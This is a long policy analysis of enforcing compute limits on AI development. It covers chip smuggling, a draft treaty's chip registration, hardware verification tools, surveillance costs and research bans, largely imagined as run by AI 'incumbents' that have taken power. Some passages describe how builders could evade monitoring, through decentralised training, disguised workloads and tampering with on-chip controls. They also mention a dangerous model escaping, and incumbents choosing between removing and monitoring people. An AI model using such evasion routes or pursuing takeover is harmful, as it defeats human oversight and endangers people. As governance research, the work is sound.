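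If a frontier run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, as assumed earlier, a builder would need about 160,000 chips to finish in three months. The table shows how that number would change if the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, and compares it with the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025.

| Years from now | Chips needed for a three-month run | Builders that 660,000 chips could supply | One builder's chips as a share of 20 million |
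|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 18,000 | 37 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 330 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 220 | 3,000 | 0.001% |

The last column shows the share of the world's end-2025 chip stock that would have to go missing and end up with one builder to make a run possible. If the stock kept growing, that share would fall faster than the table shows. The number of chips needed depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, a builder would still need about 11,000 chips after six years, while at sixfold a year, three or four chips would suffice if they had enough memory.

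At present, scattered ownership gives some protection. Epoch AI puts the Supermicro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. It is the only case on Epoch AI's list that comes near the 160,000 needed for a frontier run, and nothing suggests that one buyer got all of those chips. Most reported deals were far smaller. Chinese sellers told the New York Times in 2024 about orders of 200 to 300 chips and one of 2,000. In the table, one order of 2,000 chips would be enough in about four years, and one of the smaller orders in about six. An enforcer who can safely ignore small deals today would have to stop nearly all of them by then.

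*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium, which states learned to track because nobody could build a bomb without it. The comparison is useful for supply, since both come from a few large plants, but it fails for the quantity needed. International inspectors watch for the loss of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. That is roughly enough for one bomb, and the amount is nearly fixed because it depends on physics. In the table, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of more than 700 in six years.

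### How a worldwide enforcer would differ

A worldwide incumbent would avoid some of the difficulties the United States has had. It could search any building, and no foreign government would protect the buyers. It could also close the chip factories, whereas the United States has tried to separate permitted from forbidden customers while production more than doubled each year. Wealthy buyers and a legal resale market have supported smuggling into China, but a group hiding from a worldwide ban would have neither.

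Only about a quarter of chip smuggling seems to have been detected, often after the chips were gone. That puts the miss rate, m, in the earlier formula for the chance of serious trouble at about 0.75. In the example, Christiano's standard required a miss rate of one in 100 billion. More money and better inspectors would surely reduce the rate, but no government has shown by how much.

Builders could also stockpile chips before a ban. Barnett expects that states might do this if they anticipate a prohibition, and buyers in China had time to do it with the A100 before October 2022. If incumbents gained power gradually or announced their limits in advance, many chips could already be missing from the records when the ban began.

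The export controls also offer little evidence about how to detect misuse of chips that haven't been moved. Smugglers have to get chips past customs, and most known cases involved a shipment, an invoice or a reseller. Under a worldwide ban, a builder might misuse chips inside a licensed data centre whose recorded location was correct. Finding that builder would depend on knowing what the chips were calculating, which customs records and electricity bills can't show.

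## Designs for tracking AI chips and checking how they are used

To enforce a compute limit, the incumbents would have to know where chips are and what they are calculating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty describes in detail how governments might find out. Methods for finding large clusters already exist, but most methods for checking what chips compute have yet to be developed. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the treaty's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip within three years.

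### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute beforehand, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions.

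The draft treaty has a separate rule for existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft does not ban their use. It bans further training above 10²³ FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about six months. Fine-tuning Covenant-72B took about a fifteenth of that, which is below the treaty's reporting threshold. A builder could therefore change an existing model's behaviour quite a lot without exceeding the compute limit.

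Under the chip limit, any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Chips count as one group if they share a building, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on one job. The third condition makes decentralised training illegal even over slow connections, but an inspector who finds one of the machines may have no easy way to find the others.

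Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through memory, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

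The draft leaves the budget to the treaty's Executive Council, but the number of inspectors would depend on the number of sites. As a rough calculation, suppose every site had two resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants do. Monitoring the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would take 4,000 inspectors if each site held 10,000 of them, and 400,000 if each held 100. Scher and colleagues would therefore move small clusters into larger buildings and let the treaty's technical agency order further consolidation if there were too many sites to watch.

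### Finding the chips that already exist

The table lists the treaty's timetable for registering clusters and the methods Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a country searching its own territory. The times in the second column are based on their fairly optimistic assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline | Very useful methods |
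|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | The same, except satellites |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
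| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Most chips would be registered within days because a few large sites hold most of them, but registering most clusters would take much longer. A site with 10,000 chips is hard to hide, so finding it hardly depends on its owner's honesty. Finding clusters of fewer than about 100 chips depends on owners who report themselves or accept payment, and on police work against those who do neither.

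The treaty's main text gives countries only 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into a declared site, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. The longer period seems more realistic, because few search methods work on clusters that small. But the ratings of those methods are the judgements of people who designed the treaty, and nobody has tried such a search.

### A limit that keeps shrinking

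The sixteen-chip limit relies on the roughly five years that sixteen H100s need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 20 months. To restore the five-year delay, the enforcer would have to cut the number of chips to a third as well:

limit after t years = 16 ÷ aᵗ

Here, *a* is the yearly fall in the compute needed. The table applies the formula to four of the measured rates. The last column uses the earlier projection's gaming card, which does about a sixth of an H100's work.

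| Yearly fall in compute | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the limit is below one H100 | Years until it is below one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10.2 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 2.1-fold | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

If the limit fell threefold a year, it would be below two chips after two years, just as inspectors finished registering the last clusters of more than sixteen chips. They would then have to look for single chips, for which the timetable lists the deadline as "never".

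Cheaper hardware would subject many more owners to the limit. If the limit shrank threefold a year and each dollar bought 49 per cent more computing power every year, the price of the largest unmonitored cluster would fall from $500,000 to about $25,000 after two years, $5,600 after three and $1,250 after four, by which time the enforcer would be dealing with home computers.

The limit might not have to shrink right away, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds low. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, that would be a hundred times the limit, and the margin would last a little over four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year. The formula also assumes that research continues at its present pace, which the draft's research restrictions are mainly meant to prevent.

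The head of the treaty's technical agency could lower the limit immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there. Lowering the limit would be much quicker than finding the chips it newly covered. Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possible next step. If progress continued, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anybody could monitor those. They think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked, although an AI incumbent might disagree.

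### Which tools exist

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. "Currently deployable" means that at least a working prototype exists, while "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" look possible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The ratings come from published work rather than Ansari's own tests. The table covers ten of the twenty.

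| Tool | What an enforcer could learn or do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rents how many chips | Deployable |
| Inspection of sites | Whether chips are present and switched on | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable, but near-term for picking out AI |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
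| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Secure areas inside chips | What program a chip ran | R&D |
| Training records that inspectors can rerun | Whether a run matched its description | R&D |
| Operation counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | R&D |
| Off-switches on chips | Stop a chip that has no current licence | R&D |
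| Joint approval by several parties | Stop a run from starting until all have signed | Speculative |

Most of the usable tools watch sites and customers. Most of those that would see inside the chips still need research.

Location checks are among the cheapest. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

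maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Slow connections can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method is good at showing that a chip has not gone to another continent, but it can't identify the building. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Scher and colleagues point out that today's chips would need a software update to take part, which their owners could decline. Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to work.

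Power monitoring finds large computing sites but reveals little about what they are used for. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. About fifteen eight-chip H100 machines draw that much power, and they could draw just as much running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work for AI training.

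### Checking what the chips are doing

Software can look for signs of AI training in a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such software recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to disguise their work.

That accuracy would also produce many false alarms. Suppose data centres ran 100,000 jobs a month, of which ten were hidden training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the hidden runs and about 5,000 innocent jobs. Inspectors could examine the flagged jobs more closely, but they would have to check more than 500 innocent jobs for each hidden run.

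Another approach would make large-scale training physically difficult by limiting the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a site with slow cables could run existing models but not train new ones. Decentralised training weakens this approach because it passes far less data between chips, as the Covenant-72B run showed. Ansari found no analysis of what cable speed would stop frontier training while allowing other heavy computing.

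In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how a country could prove that it was obeying such rules. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and concluded that the inspecting side has to establish both that every declared use of chips is what its operator claims and that there is no large undeclared use in known or hidden data centres. A violator would choose the check that was easiest to evade, so the system would be about as strong as its weakest check.

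For declared training runs, the operator could save copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on computers both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same result. If a share f of the intervals were false, the chance of catching at least one by checking n of them would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

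If 5 per cent of the intervals in the record were false, 60 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the same chance would take about 3,000 checks. These figures hold only if a check always exposes a false interval, and Baker and colleagues say that testing for data and code designed to fool inspectors is an unsolved research problem.

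A builder who never declared a run would leave no record to check. To catch undeclared runs, inspectors could measure a site's total computing with power meters or other sensors and compare it with the declared total. Measurement error could conceal small runs. At a site with 100,000 chips, for example, an error of 1 per cent would equal the computing of 1,000 chips. Today's frontier run would need about 160,000 chips for three months, so 1,000 would be of little use for it. If algorithmic progress cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a run of the same capability would need fewer than 700 chips after five years, few enough for the error to conceal.

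Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They write that checking smaller activities would need more precise methods and might have to cover consumer hardware. They describe six separate ways of verifying compliance, or "layers". Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and the traffic devices might also work for smaller activities.

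They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect violators to be able to get round the three technological layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Their conclusion is much more encouraging for governments that have several years to prepare than for an enforcer who has to start now.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Chips could do much of this work if manufacturers built the rules into them. In one design that Ansari reviews, each chip contains about 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off a necessary part of the chip until the owner receives a new licence. Together the blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

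No working prototype of this design exists, but some of the parts do. H100s already count their own operations, although NVIDIA designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. The chips also have a secure area that can prove which software it is running. According to Ansari, this did not yet work in April 2026 across the many chips that a large training run would require. Intel has used a similar principle to sell processors with features that customers can unlock by paying.

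Time may be a bigger obstacle than the transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five and a half to eight years, a frontier training run that takes 160,000 chips today would take between 24 and 380. By then, a builder could do the run with a small number of old chips that lacked the controls. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think fitting controls to existing chips might take one or two years after development if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

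A builder who has a chip can also try to disable its controls. Ansari argues that breakable controls can still work. Against companies and small groups, they only need to make evasion cost more than compliance. States have laboratories that could defeat the protection on individual chips, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors could look for the damage.

This protection would weaken as the number of chips needed to build a rival AI fell. A builder who needed 160,000 chips could not tamper with each one by hand, but a builder who needed only 24 might. Inspections would also miss damage to any chips that inspectors never saw.

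### When a dangerous model already exists

Most of these tools are meant to stop anyone from making a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen "pathways" by which governments could lose the ability to do this. Three concern hardware, such as losing track of existing chips. Four would weaken limits on training, including better algorithms and decentralised training. Three involve dangerous models that already exist, and five are political.

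Barnett rates five of these as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones are failures of chip monitoring, lobbying by AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak deterrence. The five he rates as almost impossible to reverse are continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, and the development or release of a dangerous model, including one that can operate without human help. All five involve knowledge or software that people can copy. He also warns that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so governments might recognise it only after passing it.

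The pathways can lead to one another. Barnett says eight of the other fourteen could directly lead somebody to develop a dangerous model, which could then escape or make research restrictions useless by doing the research itself. His ratings are judgements, and he works for an organisation that favours a halt, but the ratings do not depend on a precise date or rate of progress.

Once such a model exists, the enforcer has to police inference rather than training. Under the earlier assumptions, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could form about 125 clusters large enough to complete a frontier training run in three months, or 1.25 million clusters of sixteen. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of one of the best open models.

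Barnett says the authorities would have to find and monitor even these small clusters. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or allow chips to run only approved models. They would also have to watch the developer for leaks, although someone might have copied the model's weights before monitoring began. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to prove they had succeeded.

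*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty tools for governing inference and gives a more optimistic account of their readiness. It finds that fifteen have a commercial basis that companies could use at full scale. But it rates each tool against the kind of misuse the tool was built to stop, and finds that the tools protect unevenly against more determined adversaries. Cryptographic proof of what a chip has run is among the least developed tools. Commercial tools may therefore help an enforcer supervise companies that sell access to AI, but they would do little about a builder who runs a copied model on private machines.

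But a single small cluster might not do much damage. Sixteen chips can run only a limited number of copies of a large model, and an AI that has to think for a long time to do anything dangerous would need more chips. Barnett accepts that if dangerous uses took a lot of computing, they might be possible only in large clusters that inspectors already watched. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is over a year old, and they expected monitoring to become harder as models improved.

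### What an AI enforcer could fix

Several of these difficulties exist because the enforcers are governments that distrust one another. Baker and colleagues look for ways to inspect a data centre without revealing its owner's models, data or military secrets, and that secrecy requirement causes much of the technical difficulty. A worldwide incumbent could demand to see everything. Four of Barnett's five political pathways would also mostly disappear under such an incumbent. The fifth, society's dependence on AI, would remain for as long as the incumbent needed human industry.

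Copies of an AI enforcer could also investigate the 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example and might design better sensors or write better tests for disguised training. They would help less with physical inspections, which would need robots or people on site.

Other gaps are physical. A small cluster gives off little heat for an observer to detect, and a disconnected chip cannot respond to a location check. Better sensors could reduce measurement error, but the amount of computing needed to build a rival AI would be shrinking at the same time.

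Incumbents that did not need human computing could avoid most of this by switching the chips off. Checking that a machine has no power is much easier than working out what it is calculating, and Scher and colleagues make shutdown the fallback whenever inspectors cannot verify a site. They also consider destroying the chips and the factories, but reject this for now because people would lose the AI services that the chips provide. Shutting down every known site would still leave the hidden chips, though builders could not replace these as they wore out.

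Barnett's analysis implies that AI incumbents would have a harder task than governments in one respect. Governments can still hope to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, but in this scenario the incumbents are such models. Copies and early versions of them might survive, and the incumbents could not easily prove that none remained. A builder who found an early version could try to retrain it instead of starting from scratch, although it might share the incumbents' aims and refuse to help.

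## Evidence on watching people and restricting research

Searching for chips works only while builders need unusual numbers of them. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, a single gaming card could match one of today's frontier runs in about eleven years, and inspectors would find dangerous hardware in ordinary homes. The enforcer would then have to watch what people do with their computers. It could delay that point by stopping research into better methods, but people can do research with a notebook or a small machine, so enforcing a research ban would also require watching people.

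### A weapon made from household materials

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what might happen if a very dangerous technology needed no rare materials. He imagines that in the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard finds a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he has to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments instead, the expelled students speculate about the reason, and some of them work it out and tell their friends. Scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own.

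In Bostrom's scenario, once the method for making bombs is public, the government has to control the ingredients. It can ban glass production and seize batteries, but pieces of glass lie everywhere and some people hide their batteries. In the more optimistic of his two endings, bombs destroy many cities, and the survivors live with paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

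Bostrom's general hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

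He finds several milder remedies too weak for a case like this. Censorship causes a short delay at best, since other people can rediscover the secret. Deterrence fails against anyone who doesn't mind being caught. Even halving the number of people who want to cause a disaster might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a sufficiently destructive technology is enough to cause it.

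That leaves preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them before they act. In Bostrom's thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Encryption wouldn't protect someone building AI, because the cameras would record whatever was on the screen. Bostrom also mentions a partial version, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear a tag.

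The tag would work better against AI builders than against bomb-makers in one respect, because a training run on a small machine takes weeks or months and the watchers would have many chances to notice it. But Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority condemns. Hardly anybody wants a city blown up, but many people living under AI incumbents might want a human-built rival to succeed. The incumbents would face far more willing builders than Bostrom's government faces bombers, and the builders' neighbours would have less reason to report them.

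### What it costs to watch a person

Bostrom writes that the world could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output if monitoring cost around $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that would total about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 figure is an assumption, not an estimate of what the system would cost.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, gives an idea of how much labor surveillance takes without automation. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people, plus a larger number of part-time informants. At an assumed salary of $25,000 a year, full-time staff at that ratio would cost about $140 per inhabitant, the same as Bostrom's figure.

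But the Stasi did not watch everyone all the time. Following one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is the work of a little over four officers. At the same salary, they would cost about $105,000 a year. Watching everybody this way would take 34 billion officers, about four times the number of people alive.

AI would remove that limit. The earlier estimate for present-day hardware assumed that a $500,000 pair of eight-chip machines could follow 100 people. If the machines last five years and use $18,000 of electricity a year, they cost about $118,000 a year, or $1,180 per person, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of human watchers. To reach $140 per person, the same pair would have to follow about 840 people. If computing costs fell as fast as Epoch AI's figures for AI chips suggest, the cost of following each person would fall to $140 in a little over five years, although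 electricity might not get cheaper at the same rate.

These are rough calculations, not measurements of a working system. Nobody has shown that a model of that size could understand 100 people's lives from video, and the figure leaves out the cameras, the network and the police who respond. The comparison is still useful because the gap between people and machines is so large. An enforcer with human staff has to choose whom to watch, but one with enough chips might be able to watch everyone. Shulman's several AI police per person would be a more intensive version of the same arrangement.

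Human police can also refuse orders, leak information or join the other side. Bostrom notes that a centralised AI police force might reliably suppress any resistance. He adds that this could weaken a ruler's motive for mass killing, because the ruler could stay in power without killing. In Soares's choice between removing people and monitoring them, incumbents with a reliable police force would therefore gain less security from removal.

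### Rare offenders and false alarms

Even when monitoring is cheap, it is hard to tell people building rival AI from everyone else. Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are trying to build one, and a monitoring system catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It would flag 9,900 builders and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in 800 of the people flagged would be a builder.

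Scarce hardware makes the task much easier. If building takes a large cluster, the enforcer can watch only the people with access to one. If there are 10 million such people, including all the builders, the same system raises only about 10,000 false alarms, and roughly half of the people it flags are guilty. The table shows how these results change as building takes less computing power and more people have enough of it.

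| People the enforcer has to screen | Builders found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per builder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 million | 9,900 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 9,900 | 1 million | 100 |
| 8 billion | 9,900 | 8 million | 800 |

The system is equally accurate in every row. In practice it would probably become less accurate as training needs less hardware, because using a cluster of 10,000 chips stands out, while training a model on a gaming card looks a lot like playing a game or editing a film.

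If building became cheaper, more people would probably also try it. A larger share of the people flagged would then be guilty, but more builders would escape. If 10,000 people tried, a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 100. If a tenth of those could do serious harm, that would be about ten people.

Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In the table, the ratio reaches a hundred to one when the enforcer has to screen a billion people. To keep the ratio at that level while screening everyone, the system could flag at most about one innocent person in 8,000.

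The enforcer could investigate people before punishing them. If it screened everyone once a year and each of the 8 million false alarms took an investigator one day, it would need about 36,000 investigators. But a builder might need only a few weeks, so yearly screening could miss them. Daily screening would take about 13 million investigators if each round produced 8 million new false alarms. AI copies could do much of this work, but the people flagged would still be investigated.

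A second, equally accurate test would reduce the 8 million false alarms to about 8,000 and still catch 9,801 of the 10,000 builders, if its errors were independent of the first test's. However, the people falsely flagged by the first test would often be programmers, scientists and hobbyists with powerful machines, and the second test would tend to flag them too.

### Objections to Bostrom's proposal

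Bostrom says very little about the drawbacks of the system he describes, but warns readers not to conclude that they are minor. He accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

*Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of human extinction, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that researchers will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warned against relying too much on governance. A forum post, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed.

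*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) sets out an opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing. Nielsen takes both views seriously and points out that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. For instance, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. By the same reasoning, a rival AI on a home computer would be less dangerous in a world full of well-defended incumbents, which would lower *h*, the chance that a missed builder causes serious harm.

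Most of the other objections concern harm to humans, which an incumbent might ignore. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression creates some of the people Bostrom is worried about, which an incumbent could not ignore. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after her experiences in China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković fears that tighter surveillance would radicalise more people, and that the greater danger would then seem to justify still tighter surveillance.

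His main illustration is a novel, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. But the effect would not have to be very strong to matter. In the example above, 10,000 builders would go uncaught without any monitoring. If monitoring caught 99 per cent of builders but increased their number a hundredfold, 10,000 would still go uncaught. That increase would take only about one person in 8,000 deciding to build.

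### Rules against research

An enforcer could try to stop the threshold from falling this far. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but necessary here, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only computing power were limited.

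They also worry about jumps in progress, on top of the steady yearly fall in the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a future jump might come with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI without deep learning that needs far less compute, in which case the treaty's compute limits would give little protection.

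Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because so few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, reward whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

If the estimate is right, an enforcer could rely on the scarcity of skilled people once chips were no longer scarce. Watching 30,000 people would produce only about 30 false alarms at the error rate used above. Even human officers could follow all 30,000 around the clock for about $3 billion a year, a small sum for a world government.

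However, the estimate covers only people able to advance the field. Repeating a published method takes less skill, and programs like nanochat are free to download. A research ban would therefore mainly hinder the development of new methods and would do little to stop people from using existing ones. Over the years, more people could also learn to advance the field unless the enforcer restricted teaching.

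Somebody would have to decide which topics to forbid. Ćirković proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another, so that society can steer away from dangerous ones before anyone invents them. AI incumbents that understood AI much better than people do might already have such a map, and could write much narrower rules than a government could. But any would-be builder could learn where to look from a narrow list, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Banning a wide area would hide the important topics but also stop a lot of harmless work.

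### Earlier attempts to control research

Governments have tried several times to keep scientific ideas from spreading. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Bostrom points out that the rules don't apply to an inventor who never asks for a patent. Someone hiding a rival AI project from an enforcer would not apply for one, so the law would not cover them.

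The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further. Its "born secret" rule classifies all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* still decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI research, since a new encryption method is mathematics that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. In the 1970s and 1980s, US agencies used export controls and other legal tools to try to block the publication and use of strong encryption, including RSA. Bostrom describes the overall effort as unsuccessful.

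Scientists have occasionally censored themselves. Before the Manhattan Project, Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission, but others refused because they wanted their results in print or thought openness was sacred. A later debate about whether to publish certain bird flu experiments probably drew more attention to them than publication would have.

This record probably makes secrecy look worse than it is, because secrets that governments kept would not appear in it, as Bostrom acknowledges. The nuclear case also shows how little secrecy can achieve by itself. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and Bostrom reports that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Nielsen recounts that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would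 be quite simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. Controlling the material has prevented much of the spread that secrecy could not. A ban on AI research would have no equivalent protection once people could build AI on ordinary computers.

A worldwide AI incumbent would have some advantages over these governments. It could read unpublished drafts and private messages, and reach journals in every country. But it would still have to recognise a dangerous idea in someone's notes, perhaps before the author did.

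### AI that does AI research

A ban that depends on watching a few thousand experts would stop working if AI could replace them. A builder would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but no rare skill and perhaps no colleagues. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because research usually takes a group of people, any of whom might reveal it. If one person ran AI researchers at home, only the models themselves could report the project from the inside.

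If a large open-weight model could do an expert's work, the world's chips could form 1.25 million sixteen-chip clusters, each running one copy, which would equal about forty times the 30,000 people in the example. Each cluster can also run several lines of work at once. The enforcer would have to switch from watching a short list of people back to watching chips, this time looking for research as well as training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures than those in their draft.

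Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. These self-reported figures are a poor measure of how much research AI does, because a model can write most of the code while people still choose the questions, design the experiments and decide which results to believe. A lone builder would need a model that could do those things too. Scher and colleagues also cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

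AI systems that do research would still need computing power for their experiments. Under a strict compute limit, a builder with thousands of AI assistants but only one small machine might have more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow the work depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works at large scale, which is unsettled. The incumbents could also use AI researchers and would have far more chips for them, so they might discover most methods first. They could then watch for signs that someone else was using those methods, but would learn little about methods they had not discovered.

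### Ordinary inspection or permanent control

People who favour limits on AI disagree about how intrusive enforcement would have to be. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, defends export controls and the tracking of AI chips. He rejects the claim that such controls amount to "a global totalitarian surveillance state" and says that many industries already follow similar rules. He seems plainly right about these controls, since inspecting a data centre does not require watching what people do at home.

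Defenders of light enforcement argue that inspection could stay ordinary for decades because governments could act before home computers became dangerous. Governments could halt the improvement of chips, stop large investments in better algorithms, and require powerful chips to run only approved programs, as phones and games consoles already do. They add that a social stigma against AI development, like the one against nuclear weapons, would keep most talented people away.

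Their opponents reply that someone could find a far more efficient way to build AI through theory alone, with no large investment for a government to notice. They also consider a law requiring people to run only approved code much more intrusive than nuclear inspection, because it would affect far more people. A phone's restrictions differ from such a law because the phone's owner can buy another kind of computer.

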